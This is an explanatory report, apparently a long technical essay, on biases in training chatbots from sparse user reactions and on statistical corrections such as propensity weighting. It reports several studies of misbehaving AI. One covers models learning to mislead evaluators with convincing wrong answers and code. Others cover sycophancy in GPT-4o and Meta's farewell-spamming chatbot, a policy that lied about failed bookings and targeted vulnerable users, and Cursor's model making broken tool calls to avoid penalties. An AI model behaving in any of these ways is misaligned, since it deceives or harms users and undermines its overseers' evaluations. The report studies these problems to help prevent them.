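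|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The rates for wrong outputs cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase cannot be explained by the two versions failing different problems.

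Selection cannot explain this either, because the team drew 250 questions at random for each dataset and had people judge both models' outputs. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs and wrote slightly more tests when judging their programs. The question-answering models had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence. The programming models wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When the team trained models on correctness itself, they became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

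The programming result is partly due to the chosen reward, which was designed to imitate human checking rather than learn it from human judgments. But the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes was not designed that way, and it produced a similar increase. In a later version of their paper, Lang and colleagues cite Wen's experiment as evidence consistent with deceptive inflation. Both papers concern evaluators with limited time or information, so the rates would probably differ for experts who could run every test and read the whole passage.

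This distinction affects what a team should collect next. If users judge answers accurately but react to only some of them, ratings of a random sample will help. If 65 percent of wrong answers look right to users, ratings of a random sample will accurately measure how often users approve of answers but won't show that the approved answers are wrong.

### When decisions are worth learning from

Human decisions can also reflect knowledge that recorded outcomes lack. If doctors never order a certain test for a certain kind of patient, overlap fails and a model trained on test results has to extrapolate to those patients. But the doctors may have good reasons to think the test is unnecessary.

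De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from experts where they agree and from outcomes elsewhere. Usually only one expert has judged each case, so their agreement has to be estimated:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions, and find the cases where it predicts one decision with at least 95 percent probability.
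2. Check that the prediction does not rest on one or a few experts, by estimating how much it would change if each expert's cases counted slightly more.
3. In the remaining high-agreement cases, use the decision as the label. In all other cases, use the observed outcome.

If 95 percent of decisions in a group of similar cases go the same way, unrecorded information can have changed only a few of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore argue that such information is not a major problem for identifying agreement. It can still distort the outcome labels used elsewhere.

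They applied the method to 46,544 calls made to the Allegheny County child maltreatment hotline before the county used a risk model. The recorded outcome was whether a child entered foster care within two years. This outcome is narrow even when it is known, because a child may be at risk without needing to leave home, so they also checked whether investigators confirmed the allegation and whether the family was offered services. They used neither of these two additional outcomes to train the models.

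A model trained on foster care placements predicted placements well but failed to prioritize many of the other cases that needed help. A model trained on call workers' decisions was instead weak at predicting placements. Training on the combined labels considerably improved precision (the share of a model's highest-scored cases that had the outcome in question) for confirmed allegations and services, while maintaining performance on placements.

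These results show that the workers' decisions contained information about risk that placements did not capture. The results are weaker evidence that the method works where outcomes are missing, because the team could measure precision only on calls that workers had chosen to investigate. It is unknown whether the workers were right to dismiss the other calls.

The team could check for that kind of error in simulations based on emergency department records. Twenty simulated experts decided which patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was hospital admission, which missed some of the patients who needed priority. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

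| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Decisions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All often wrong about the same kind of patient | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The method withstands even severe bias unless all the experts act on it nearly every time, in which case it treats the bias as expertise. These figures are for the setting where every patient's outcome is available. When the team hid the outcomes of patients whom experts turned away, the combined labels scored 0.594 in the last case, and outcomes alone scored 0.695.

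In another simulation, one expert saw 95 percent of the women and turned them all away. The combined model scored about 0.80 with a strict check on individual experts, but 0.596 when the team made the check so loose that one expert's decisions could count as agreement.

For AI feedback, this method works when moderators read a report and decide to close it, because closing a report expresses a judgment. It does not work for users' silence. In the example chatbot, fewer than 5 percent of users react on either topic, so a model could predict silence with over 95 percent confidence in almost every case. The method would then treat silence as a judgment shared by all users, although most silent users were simply satisfied.

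### Tests a team can run

The most direct check is to test whether reward scores predict which answers draw reactions among answers known to be equally good. Suppose experts have given 400 answers the same grade for accuracy and usefulness. The team trains a separate model to predict which answers draw reactions, then compares the average reward score of the 200 most likely to draw one with that of the other 200. If the scores reflect quality alone, the two averages should be about the same. If the reward model counts a missing reaction as zero, and satisfied users react ten times as often to the first group, the averages would differ by about 2.3 in log-odds.

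Answers with the same broad grade, such as "acceptable", can still differ in quality, and the better ones may deserve both more reactions and higher scores. In a stricter test, the team compares each answer with a copy that has a farewell added. Experts confirm that the edit made the answer no better or worse, and the team measures how much the score changes. The association can also be negative. In the invented lending example, the model gave higher scores to applicants with irregular incomes, whom the loan officer approved less often.

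Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true labels for a small subset of cases to decide whether a suspicious feature belongs in the model. The subset can be large enough to compare models even if it is too small to train on. A team trains one model with the feature and one without it on the recorded labels, then checks which better predicts the true labels. If true labels are impossible to get, the team can simulate them under several plausible assumptions and see whether the choice of model changes.

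Some outcomes can be observed whether or not anyone selects the item. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023) compared doctors' decisions about heart attack testing with the risk that an algorithm predicted. They then used one such outcome, patients' later health, to judge whether the doctors had made mistakes or known something the algorithm did not. They found that doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit. A coding assistant's developers could similarly check whether its code passes the project's tests, as long as those tests run for every user, including those who never rate an answer.

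A team that trains a model on expert decisions can also compare how often the model selects people from each group before and after adding those decisions. In simulations by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 10 to 21 percentage points when the method worked despite the bias, and by 59 points when it failed. A shift can also be a correction, as when a model selects more Black patients because it uses a better measure of health need. The comparison can therefore help a team decide where to look for bias that the experts share, but it does not prove that the experts were wrong.

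Finally, the team can check the labelers on tasks with known answers before and after it trains the policy. It should use new outputs each time, because people who judged the old model accurately may misjudge the new one. If approval rises but correctness does not, as in Wen's experiment, the labelers need more time, better tools or more expertise. Developers cannot rely on reading a few examples themselves, since the same convincing mistakes may fool them. If the labelers are accurate on a random set of outputs but ratings of the deployed chatbot still favor worse answers, selection is the more likely explanation.

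## When the trained model changes which feedback arrives

When a company regularly retrains its chatbot on user feedback, the feedback log changes with each new policy. The policy generates answers, users react to some of them, and the company trains a reward model on those reactions. It then uses the reward model to retrain the policy, which generates the answers in the next log.

In the invented farewell example, suppose 5 percent of the answers to a user's last question are vague replies with a warm farewell, and the rest are accurate reference answers. The farewells get 60 thumbs up per 10,000, and the reference answers get 9. With τ at 0.4, one round of training multiplies the odds of a farewell by about 116. The team then collects a new log and trains again from the new policy.

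| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farewells | 5% | 86% | 99.9% |
| Thumbs up per 10,000 answers | 12 | 53 | 60 |
| Satisfied users | 88.5% | 64% | 60% |
| Thumbs up for reference answers, per 10,000 answers | 8.6 | 1.3 | 0.01 |

After one round, the dashboard shows more than four times as many thumbs up, although satisfaction has fallen by 24 points. After two rounds, the team would have to log about 800,000 answers to expect one thumbs up for a reference answer.

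New data correct some mistakes. If the reward model overestimates how often users react to farewells, the next log will contain many farewells with few reactions, and the estimate will fall. But if users do react more readily to farewells, each new log will show this, and the reward model will never learn that those users were less satisfied.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, on a signal of this kind. Users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. Hearts are most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give one as they end a conversation.

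The team collected a million responses, coded 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise. They raised the share of hearts in this dataset to 10 percent, which shifts all predicted log-odds by about the same amount and so does not change the ranking. They then trained a model built on Llama 3 8B to predict a heart from the response and up to ten earlier turns. Its AUC was 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations.

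They next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy. At each step, the policy generated four answers to a prompt, and training with a KL penalty reinforced the highest-scoring one. All three used a helpfulness reward (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3), both learned from annotators. The versions differed only in the weight they gave to hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

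| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in average predicted probability of a heart | – | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger increase is from about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to 1,280, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 37 percent. The smaller increase has an interval of 0.7 to 19 percent, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one user may send many.

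Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 percent, but percentages mean little here because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. The gap of 0.25 between the first and third versions is easier to interpret. If it applied to a typical pair of answers, annotators would prefer the third version's answer about 44 percent of the time.

Both versions trained on hearts wrote more cheerfully and ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question. The version with the highest weight overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes said goodbye on several turns in a row, most often when the user's message was unclear.

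In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If that ratio held in the live test, the additional farewells would explain only about 2 points of the 28 percent increase in hearts. Most of the increase must have come from changes that are harder to count, such as the more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

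### What a correlation of 0.95 shows

Before training these policies, the team tested the reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them directly optimized for hearts. They averaged each version's scores on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with changes in heart rate that Meta measured in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. Even with only ten versions, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

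This is good evidence that hearts are predictable. The predictions also stayed reasonably accurate once the policy was training against them, since the predicted increases of 18 and 33 percent both lie within the intervals for the live increases. The repeated goodbyes may be a reward model error, because few users would give a heart to the third goodbye in a row. But most of the gain came from users actually pressing the heart more often. A more accurate reward model, one of the remedies the paper suggests, would still favor responses that get hearts.

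By the product formula, a version can earn more hearts because more users are satisfied or because satisfied users react more readily, so the correlation does not show that hearts measure quality. The correlation could have been just as high if all ten versions had satisfied users equally and differed only in how readily those users reacted.

Han and colleagues say they do not claim to optimize true satisfaction, but they call hearts a solid proxy for it. Their evidence is that users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 percent higher odds of returning, compared with 5 percent for the same difference in thumbs up.

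That comparison is between users, but the decision is between models. Someone who enjoys chatting with an AI may give hearts and come back whatever the model does. The effect would also be tiny, since the live test raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points. If the first-day share means hearts per message, the regression implies that this would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02 percent. The paper's metrics for the three versions do not include retention.

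Other results in the paper suggest that hearts are a poor measure of quality. The reward model was bad at telling factual from non-factual responses, and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely give a refusal a heart. The team concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They still recommend checking the score before each release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

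### Four biases and a failed release

Nie and colleagues, who work on Meta's AI characters, stopped optimizing such signals directly. They had trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart or a thumb, or write feedback, and found four biases.

Two of these effects depend on when users react. Users often skip a clarifying question and rate the concrete answer that follows, so the thumbs model favored long answers over questions. They also tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, so the model rewarded those too.

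The other two come from the rest of the conversation. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions by recognizing the use without judging the answer. The resulting bonus for some uses cancels out when training compares answers to the same prompt. It does harm when an answer can steer the conversation towards a use with more positive reactions, or when a team keeps only answers above a fixed score. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns.

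The team's twelfth version, V12, added to their doubts. They measure progress partly by the win rate, how often a reward model prefers the new version's answer to the old one's. On prompts from user traffic, V12's win rate was 70.7 percent, above the usual 50 to 65. On internal traffic it was only 43.7 percent. In the live test, the share of users who engaged barely changed (+0.05 percent), and the amount of engagement among those users fell by 2.9 percent. V12 also used far more emoji than most versions.

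Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably. They now keep win rates below 65 percent and treat a large difference between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. V12 is weaker evidence against user signals in particular, because the main part of the reward came from annotators' choices and the paper does not separate their effect from that of user signals.

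The team now uses just the models for continuing and for thumbs up, and only to help rank candidate answers. A policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Picking the best of k answers can multiply the probability of any kind of answer by at most k, far less than the factor of 116 in the farewell example. This limit applies to each round separately. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four answers, but they updated the policy and repeated the process for about 10,000 steps.

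An earlier model's style can also return through the prompts, which in this kind of training are unfinished conversations that already contain a model's answers. When Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns, and now clean the prompts as well.

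Collecting new data is still useful. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer in 72.5 percent of pairs from the latest batch of that data, but in only 57.2 percent of pairs from October. After the team added the October data, the model's accuracy on the October pairs rose to 72.1 percent. Training on conversations with the latest policy instead of older policies also raised engagement by 10.6 percent in a live test.

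### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case in which user feedback may have made a chatbot worse. The updated model, which reached all ChatGPT users by April 25, flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

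OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It called the signal often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but said user feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

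OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the use of thumbs data, memory and fresher data, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data are therefore a suspected cause, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that isolates their effect.

The account is clearer about why testing missed the problem. The offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive user signals.

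Those user tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because thumbs ratings were part of both the reward and the test, a model that had learned to win approval would have tended to pass, much as the lender's model passed its test on held-back loans. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over concerns about behavior even when user tests look good, and that it is adding evaluations for sycophancy.

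### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the whole feedback loop with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In each round, a policy based on Llama 3 8B talked to users played by another language model, and the team then trained the policy on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

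In one setting, the policy tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Simulated users gave bad ratings when the policy admitted the error. After training, the policy often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users asked whether they should do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the policy learned to encourage them. The policy here influences both which answers the user judges and how the user judges later ones. The team concedes that this setting is unrealistic.

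Their most worrying result came from a therapy setting in which only 2 percent of users gave good ratings when the policy encouraged harmful habits. The policy learned to recognize these users from their background information and encourage their harmful habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 400 conversations would include about eight with such users, so the average quality of the sample would hardly change. The policy's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training.

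Mixing in standard safety data did little to prevent this kind of harm, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. The team also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the filter also selected which conversations the policy learned from, so training reinforced behavior that the filter missed. In the booking setting, the policy stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking.

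These experiments don't measure how many real users would reward such behavior, because the team wrote the instructions for the simulated users. They show that a model trained with a standard method will learn to identify and exploit such users if they exist and the conversation contains signs of who they are.

### Zero, discarded or worst case

A team also has to decide what to do with answers that have no feedback. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, retrains its Composer model on users' responses as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those calls never led to a negative reward.

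In many training methods, discarding an example can favor the behavior that led to the discard. Policy-gradient methods raise or lower an answer's probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, often the average reward. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the average over all tasks is 0.2. On a hard task where 30 percent of attempts succeed, an attempt earns −0.4 on average, which is 0.6 below the baseline, so training makes attempts less likely. A discarded example has no effect, as if it had earned the baseline of 0.2. Broken calls, which are discarded, therefore gain the probability that attempts lose.

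Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples, which was correct because a broken call does not help the user. A similar problem with clarifying questions was harder to fix. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Counting every question as a failure would have discouraged the model from asking even when a request was ambiguous, so Cursor changed the reward function to stabilize how often the model edits.

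How missing labels are treated matters even more for a chatbot, because almost every label is missing. Suppose a thumbs up counts as +1 and a thumbs down as −1. The table adds a third answer to the farewell example, an evasive reply that satisfies 30 percent of users and draws no reactions. For the other two answers, 1 percent of dissatisfied users react, as before.

| | Accurate reference answer | Warm farewell | Evasive reply |
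|---|---|---|---|
| Average if everyone reacted | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Silence counts as 0 | −0.0001 | +0.002 | 0 |
| Silence discarded | −0.05 | +0.20 | No score |
| Silence counts as −1 | −0.998 | −0.988 | −1 |

If silence counts as zero, the evasive reply scores higher than the accurate answer, and the policy learns to avoid reactions that might be negative. If the team discards silence, the evasive reply has no score of its own, so its ranking depends on how the reward model extrapolates. The worst-case rule correctly ranks the evasive reply last, but it also rewards anything that makes users react more often. All three rules rank the farewell above the accurate answer, because none of them adds information about the silent users.

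The meaning of a zero also depends on the scale. Meta's heart model uses only the labels 0 and 1, so a silent user's zero is the worst possible label.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) presents a general theory of rewards that exist but go unseen. It gives the example of a household robot whose owner is out. If the robot spills water, nobody scolds it, but the spill is still bad. A separate process called the monitor determines whether the robot sees each reward. The robot's goal is to maximize the total reward, including the part it never sees, plus any rewards or penalties from monitoring. It should therefore not treat a missing reward as a sign that all behavior is equally good, and it should not gain by avoiding the monitor or damaging the sensors. Composer gained in this way by making broken tool calls.

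Many learning algorithms assume that an untried action is excellent until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this approach can fail. An agent in a corridor can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it sees what a coin is worth only if it first accepts a penalty for pressing a button. If it doesn't press the button, it never learns that its estimate for the small coin is too high, so it keeps collecting that coin because it is closer. The paper's solution is to send the agent to the options it has tried least, even when they look worse. For a chatbot, paying for reviews would be the equivalent of pressing the button, and a team can also choose at random which answers to review.

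Some rewards can never be seen. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold, or left to either a snake or a more valuable treasure. If the agent can never see what happens on the left, the safest rule is to assume the snake and take the gold, though it may miss the treasure without ever finding out. This policy is minimax-optimal, meaning it does as well as possible under the worst values the hidden rewards could have.

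Pessimism can also stop an agent from trying actions whose rewards are hard but not impossible to observe. The algorithm therefore has a second part that seeks out any reward it might still be able to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues proved a limit on how much experience the algorithm needs, and it learned faster than the method from *Beyond Optimism* in more than four dozen test environments.

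Unlike counting every silence as −1, this approach assumes the worst only about actions whose reward the agent has never seen. For other actions, it averages the observed rewards. In the table, the evasive reply would get −1 and the other two would stay at −0.05 and +0.20, so the farewell would still score highest. The average is reliable only if hidden rewards resemble visible ones. For the reference answer they don't, because only 0.1 percent of satisfied users react, compared with 1 percent of dissatisfied users.

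The test environments are also far simpler than a conversation. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) have begun to study agents that generalize from monitored situations to unmonitored ones, which a reward model must also do.

### The case for user feedback

Companies have good reasons to keep using these signals. Han and colleagues had 100,000 free hearts to train on, even though users gave only one per 1,000 messages. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and their judgments may differ from users' judgments, as they did for BlenderBot. A careful annotator is probably the better judge of whether a date is correct, but only the user knows whether an answer solved their problem.

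Users usually give feedback on one response, while annotators compare two. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting pairs from a public Anthropic dataset into single responses, each labeled 1 or 0. A reward model trained on the single responses was only 3 points less accurate at picking the better answer in a pair than one trained on the pairs. But every response in the test had a label, so it did not measure the effect of users choosing which responses to rate.

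Annotators are harder for a policy to target individually than users are, an advantage that more user data cannot provide. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, but may have a good deal about the user it is talking to, so it can tailor its behavior to that user's weaknesses.

A company can record some signals for every user, which avoids the problem of who chooses to react. Cursor tracks whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction. In a live test of a model trained on user responses, Jackson and colleagues found that edits persisted 2.3 percent more often and dissatisfied messages fell by 3.1 percent. Code that stays is closer to what a programmer wants than a heart reaction is, although bad code can stay if nobody notices the fault.

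For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is whether users come back. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), Zhu, Cahn and colleagues tried to make users more likely to return to Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. Their model predicts 39 user behaviors, including agreement, complaints, new insights and returning on a later day.

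In simulated conversations, choosing answers by the predicted chance that the user would return worked poorly, because one answer rarely changes that chance much. Choosing them by a weighted combination of 26 signals raised predicted retention more than twice as much. In a live test, a policy trained on such a combination significantly improved actual retention.

The optimization method also mattered. When the team used the same combination as a reward for online reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much information. Like Nie and colleagues, they got better results by using the scores to choose among answers the model already produced.

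A team that looked only at retention could also mistake a sycophantic policy for a good one. In the simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding user agreement alone achieved about 95 percent of the combination's gain in predicted retention. The problem was visible in this case because users wrote shorter messages and revealed less in them.

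## Correcting by weights and imputed labels

When users rarely rate a certain kind of answer, an engineer can give each of those ratings more weight or train a model to predict the missing ones. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the weighting method for sample surveys in 1952. In 1994, James Robins and colleagues combined weights with predictions for medical data. Researchers working on reward models now use both methods and often claim that the result is unbiased.

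### Weighting ten answers

In this invented example, ten users each read one chatbot answer. They rate coding answers with probability 3/4 and other answers with probability 1/3, whether or not they are satisfied, and the engineer knows both probabilities. Real users rate answers far less often, but high probabilities keep the table short. The engineer can see whether the user was satisfied only for the five rated answers.

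| Answer | Topic | Satisfied | Propensity | Rated | Weighted label | Prediction | Prediction plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | 1 | 3/4 | Yes | 1.33 | 0.8 | 1.07 |
| 2 | Coding | 0 | 3/4 | Yes | 0 | 0.3 | −0.10 |
| 3 | Coding | 0 | 3/4 | Yes | 0 | 0.4 | −0.13 |
| 4 | Coding | 1 | 3/4 | No | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Other | 1 | 1/3 | Yes | 3 | 0.9 | 1.20 |
| 6 | Other | 1 | 1/3 | Yes | 3 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
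| 7 | Other | 1 | 1/3 | No | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 8 | Other | 1 | 1/3 | No | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 9 | Other | 1 | 1/3 | No | 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 10 | Other | 0 | 1/3 | No | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| **Average** | | **0.70** | | | **0.73** | **0.65** | **0.67** |

Seven of the ten users are satisfied, but only three of the five ratings (60 percent) are positive, because users rate coding answers more often and like them less. Inverse propensity weighting divides each recorded label by its propensity e and averages over all ten answers:

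weighted estimate = average of S × Y* / e

A rating with a propensity of 1/3 counts three times, for itself and for two similar answers that nobody rated. The weighted labels add up to 7.33, so the estimate is 73 percent.

To see why this works, take all answers with the same features X. If reacting and being satisfied are independent among them, the average of S × Y* / e is

P(S = 1 given X) × P(Y* = 1 given X) / e

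The first factor equals e, so the two cancel and leave the satisfaction rate. The method therefore needs correct propensities and labels that are missing at random. It also needs overlap, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of answer that nobody rates.

An unbiased method is correct on average over all the sets of users who might have reacted, but a single estimate can be far off. In this example, the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

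### Adding predictions

The engineer could instead predict satisfaction for every answer and average the predictions, which gives 65 percent here. That estimate inherits any error in the prediction model. The doubly robust estimator uses the rated answers to correct the predictions g:

doubly robust estimate = average of [g + S × (Y* − g) / e]

For answer 6, the model predicted 0.8 and the user was satisfied, so the error of 0.2 counts three times and raises the term from 0.8 to 1.4. Unrated answers keep their predictions. The total is 6.73, or 67 percent.

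On this draw, the doubly robust estimate is only slightly closer to the truth than the weighted one. Its advantage is clearer over many draws, where its standard deviation is 8 points instead of 33, because the weights now multiply the prediction errors, which are smaller than the labels. The engineer should fit the prediction model on different ratings from those used to correct it, so that overfitting doesn't bias the correction.

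The name comes from what happens when the engineer's propensities ê or predictions are wrong. The bias is then

average of (e/ê − 1) × (Y* − g)

The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the propensities are right or the predictions are right on average for each kind of answer. It can still be biased if both are wrong. Suppose the engineer wrongly uses a propensity of 1/2 for all ten answers. The weighted estimate then averages 63 percent and the doubly robust estimate 67.5 percent, when the truth is 70 percent.

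### Why small propensities cause trouble

If users react independently, the variance of the weighted estimate for n answers is

(1/n²) × sum of Y*² × (1 − e) / e

For the doubly robust estimate, (Y* − g)² replaces Y*². The factor (1 − e)/e is 2 when the propensity e is 1/3, 99 when it is 1 percent, and 999 when it is 0.1 percent, the rate at which Meta's users give hearts.

Suppose a million answers each have a 0.1 percent chance of being rated, and 80 percent satisfy users. The weighted estimate has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A plain average of the same 1,000 or so ratings would be unbiased in this case, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. Self-normalization, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of answers, removes the extra noise here. It helps less when a few ratings account for most of the total weight.

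Engineers also cap large weights, which makes the estimates vary less but adds some bias. Capping the weights in the table at 2 reduces the standard deviation from 33 to 23 points, but it also lowers the average estimate from 70 to 53 percent.

Errors in small propensities also have large effects. If the true propensity is 1 percent and the engineer estimates 0.5 percent, each rating counts 200 times instead of 100, and its contribution to the variance quadruples.

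### What recommender systems contributed

Film and shopping sites had this problem long before chatbots did, because people mostly rate what they chose to watch or buy. MovieLens-100K, a standard test set, contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, so 94 percent of the possible ratings are missing. *Unified Minimax Optimization Framework for Propensity Score Estimation in Debiased Recommendation* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces propensity weighting in this field to a 2016 paper by Schnabel and colleagues, and the doubly robust version to 2019.

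To train a model rather than estimate an average, engineers replace each item's label with the model's loss on that item. The weighted training loss then matches, on average, the loss they would have computed if every item had been rated.

Most later work tries to estimate better propensities. Zheng and colleagues compared methods that aim for low bias, low variance, calibration (an estimated 10 percent should mean 10 percent), or balance between rated and unrated items. Improving one often left the others poor, so they built a method that trains against the worst combination of all four. To test it, they used a model to fill in the missing MovieLens ratings and simulated who would rate what. In one version, people revealed a five-star opinion 40 percent of the time and a one- or two-star opinion 2.6 percent of the time.

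In that simulation, the rating itself determines its chance of appearing. The researchers knew all the ratings, so they also knew the correct propensities, but a company would have to estimate them from a log that doesn't contain all the ratings. This is somewhat easier for recommender systems, because many people rate the same film and one person rates many films, while a chatbot answer usually has only one reader.

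Double robustness does not protect against bias when satisfaction affects who reacts. In the original chatbot example, 2 percent of satisfied and 10 percent of dissatisfied users react, and weighting by each topic's reaction rate gives an estimate of 48 percent satisfaction instead of the true 80 percent. A prediction model fitted to the ratings predicts 32 percent satisfaction for coding answers and 64 percent for other answers. Its errors on the rated answers average zero, so the doubly robust estimate is also 48 percent. The two methods agree because they rely on the same false assumption, so their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

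This limits what weights can do for a reward model trained on user reactions. Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, use clicks, copies and upvotes, and correct for two problems. One part of their loss models how users come to record the wrong opinion. A standard correction of this kind, for labels that flip 10 percent of the time, replaces the loss for a recorded thumbs up with

(0.9 × loss if satisfied − 0.1 × loss if dissatisfied) / 0.8

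This equals the loss on the true label when averaged over the flips, if the flip rate is right. The other part of the method weights each response by the inverse of its estimated probability of drawing feedback. The team reports gains of 49.2 percent on WildGuardMix and 32.7 percent on HarmBench, two sets of harmful prompts.

They describe users as reacting mainly to responses they feel strongly about. A propensity that depends on the response can correct for this if the response determines how strongly its reader feels. If two people read the same response and only the annoyed one clicks, the weights will be wrong even if the model perfectly predicts how often that response gets a click.

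### The chance that a model wrote an answer

Off-policy evaluation, which uses an old model's feedback to evaluate a new model, relies on a different propensity: the old model's probability of giving each answer. Suppose the old model gave carpet answers A and B equally often, and the new one gives A 88 percent of the time. An engineer can weight each old rating of A by 0.88/0.5 = 1.76 and each old rating of B by 0.12/0.5 = 0.24. If 90 percent of users like A and 60 percent like B, the weighted ratings correctly predict 86 percent satisfaction with the new model.

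A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability that the old model would write answer A. But the engineer has to estimate the probability that a user reacts, because it depends on the user's moods and habits. If the log contains only voluntary ratings, the engineer needs both corrections. With a 2 percent reaction rate, each rating of answer A would count 1.76/0.02 = 88 times.

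Weights computed from the known probabilities can be extreme, because the ratio between the two models multiplies over tokens. If the new model is 1.05 times as likely as the old one to produce each token of a 200-token answer, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. If it is 0.95 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A handful of answers in the log can therefore carry nearly all the weight, even when the two models differ only slightly on each token.

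Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then about 14 percent of the number of logged examples with 200 tokens, and less than 0.01 percent with 1,000 tokens.

### Evaluating a new model from an old log

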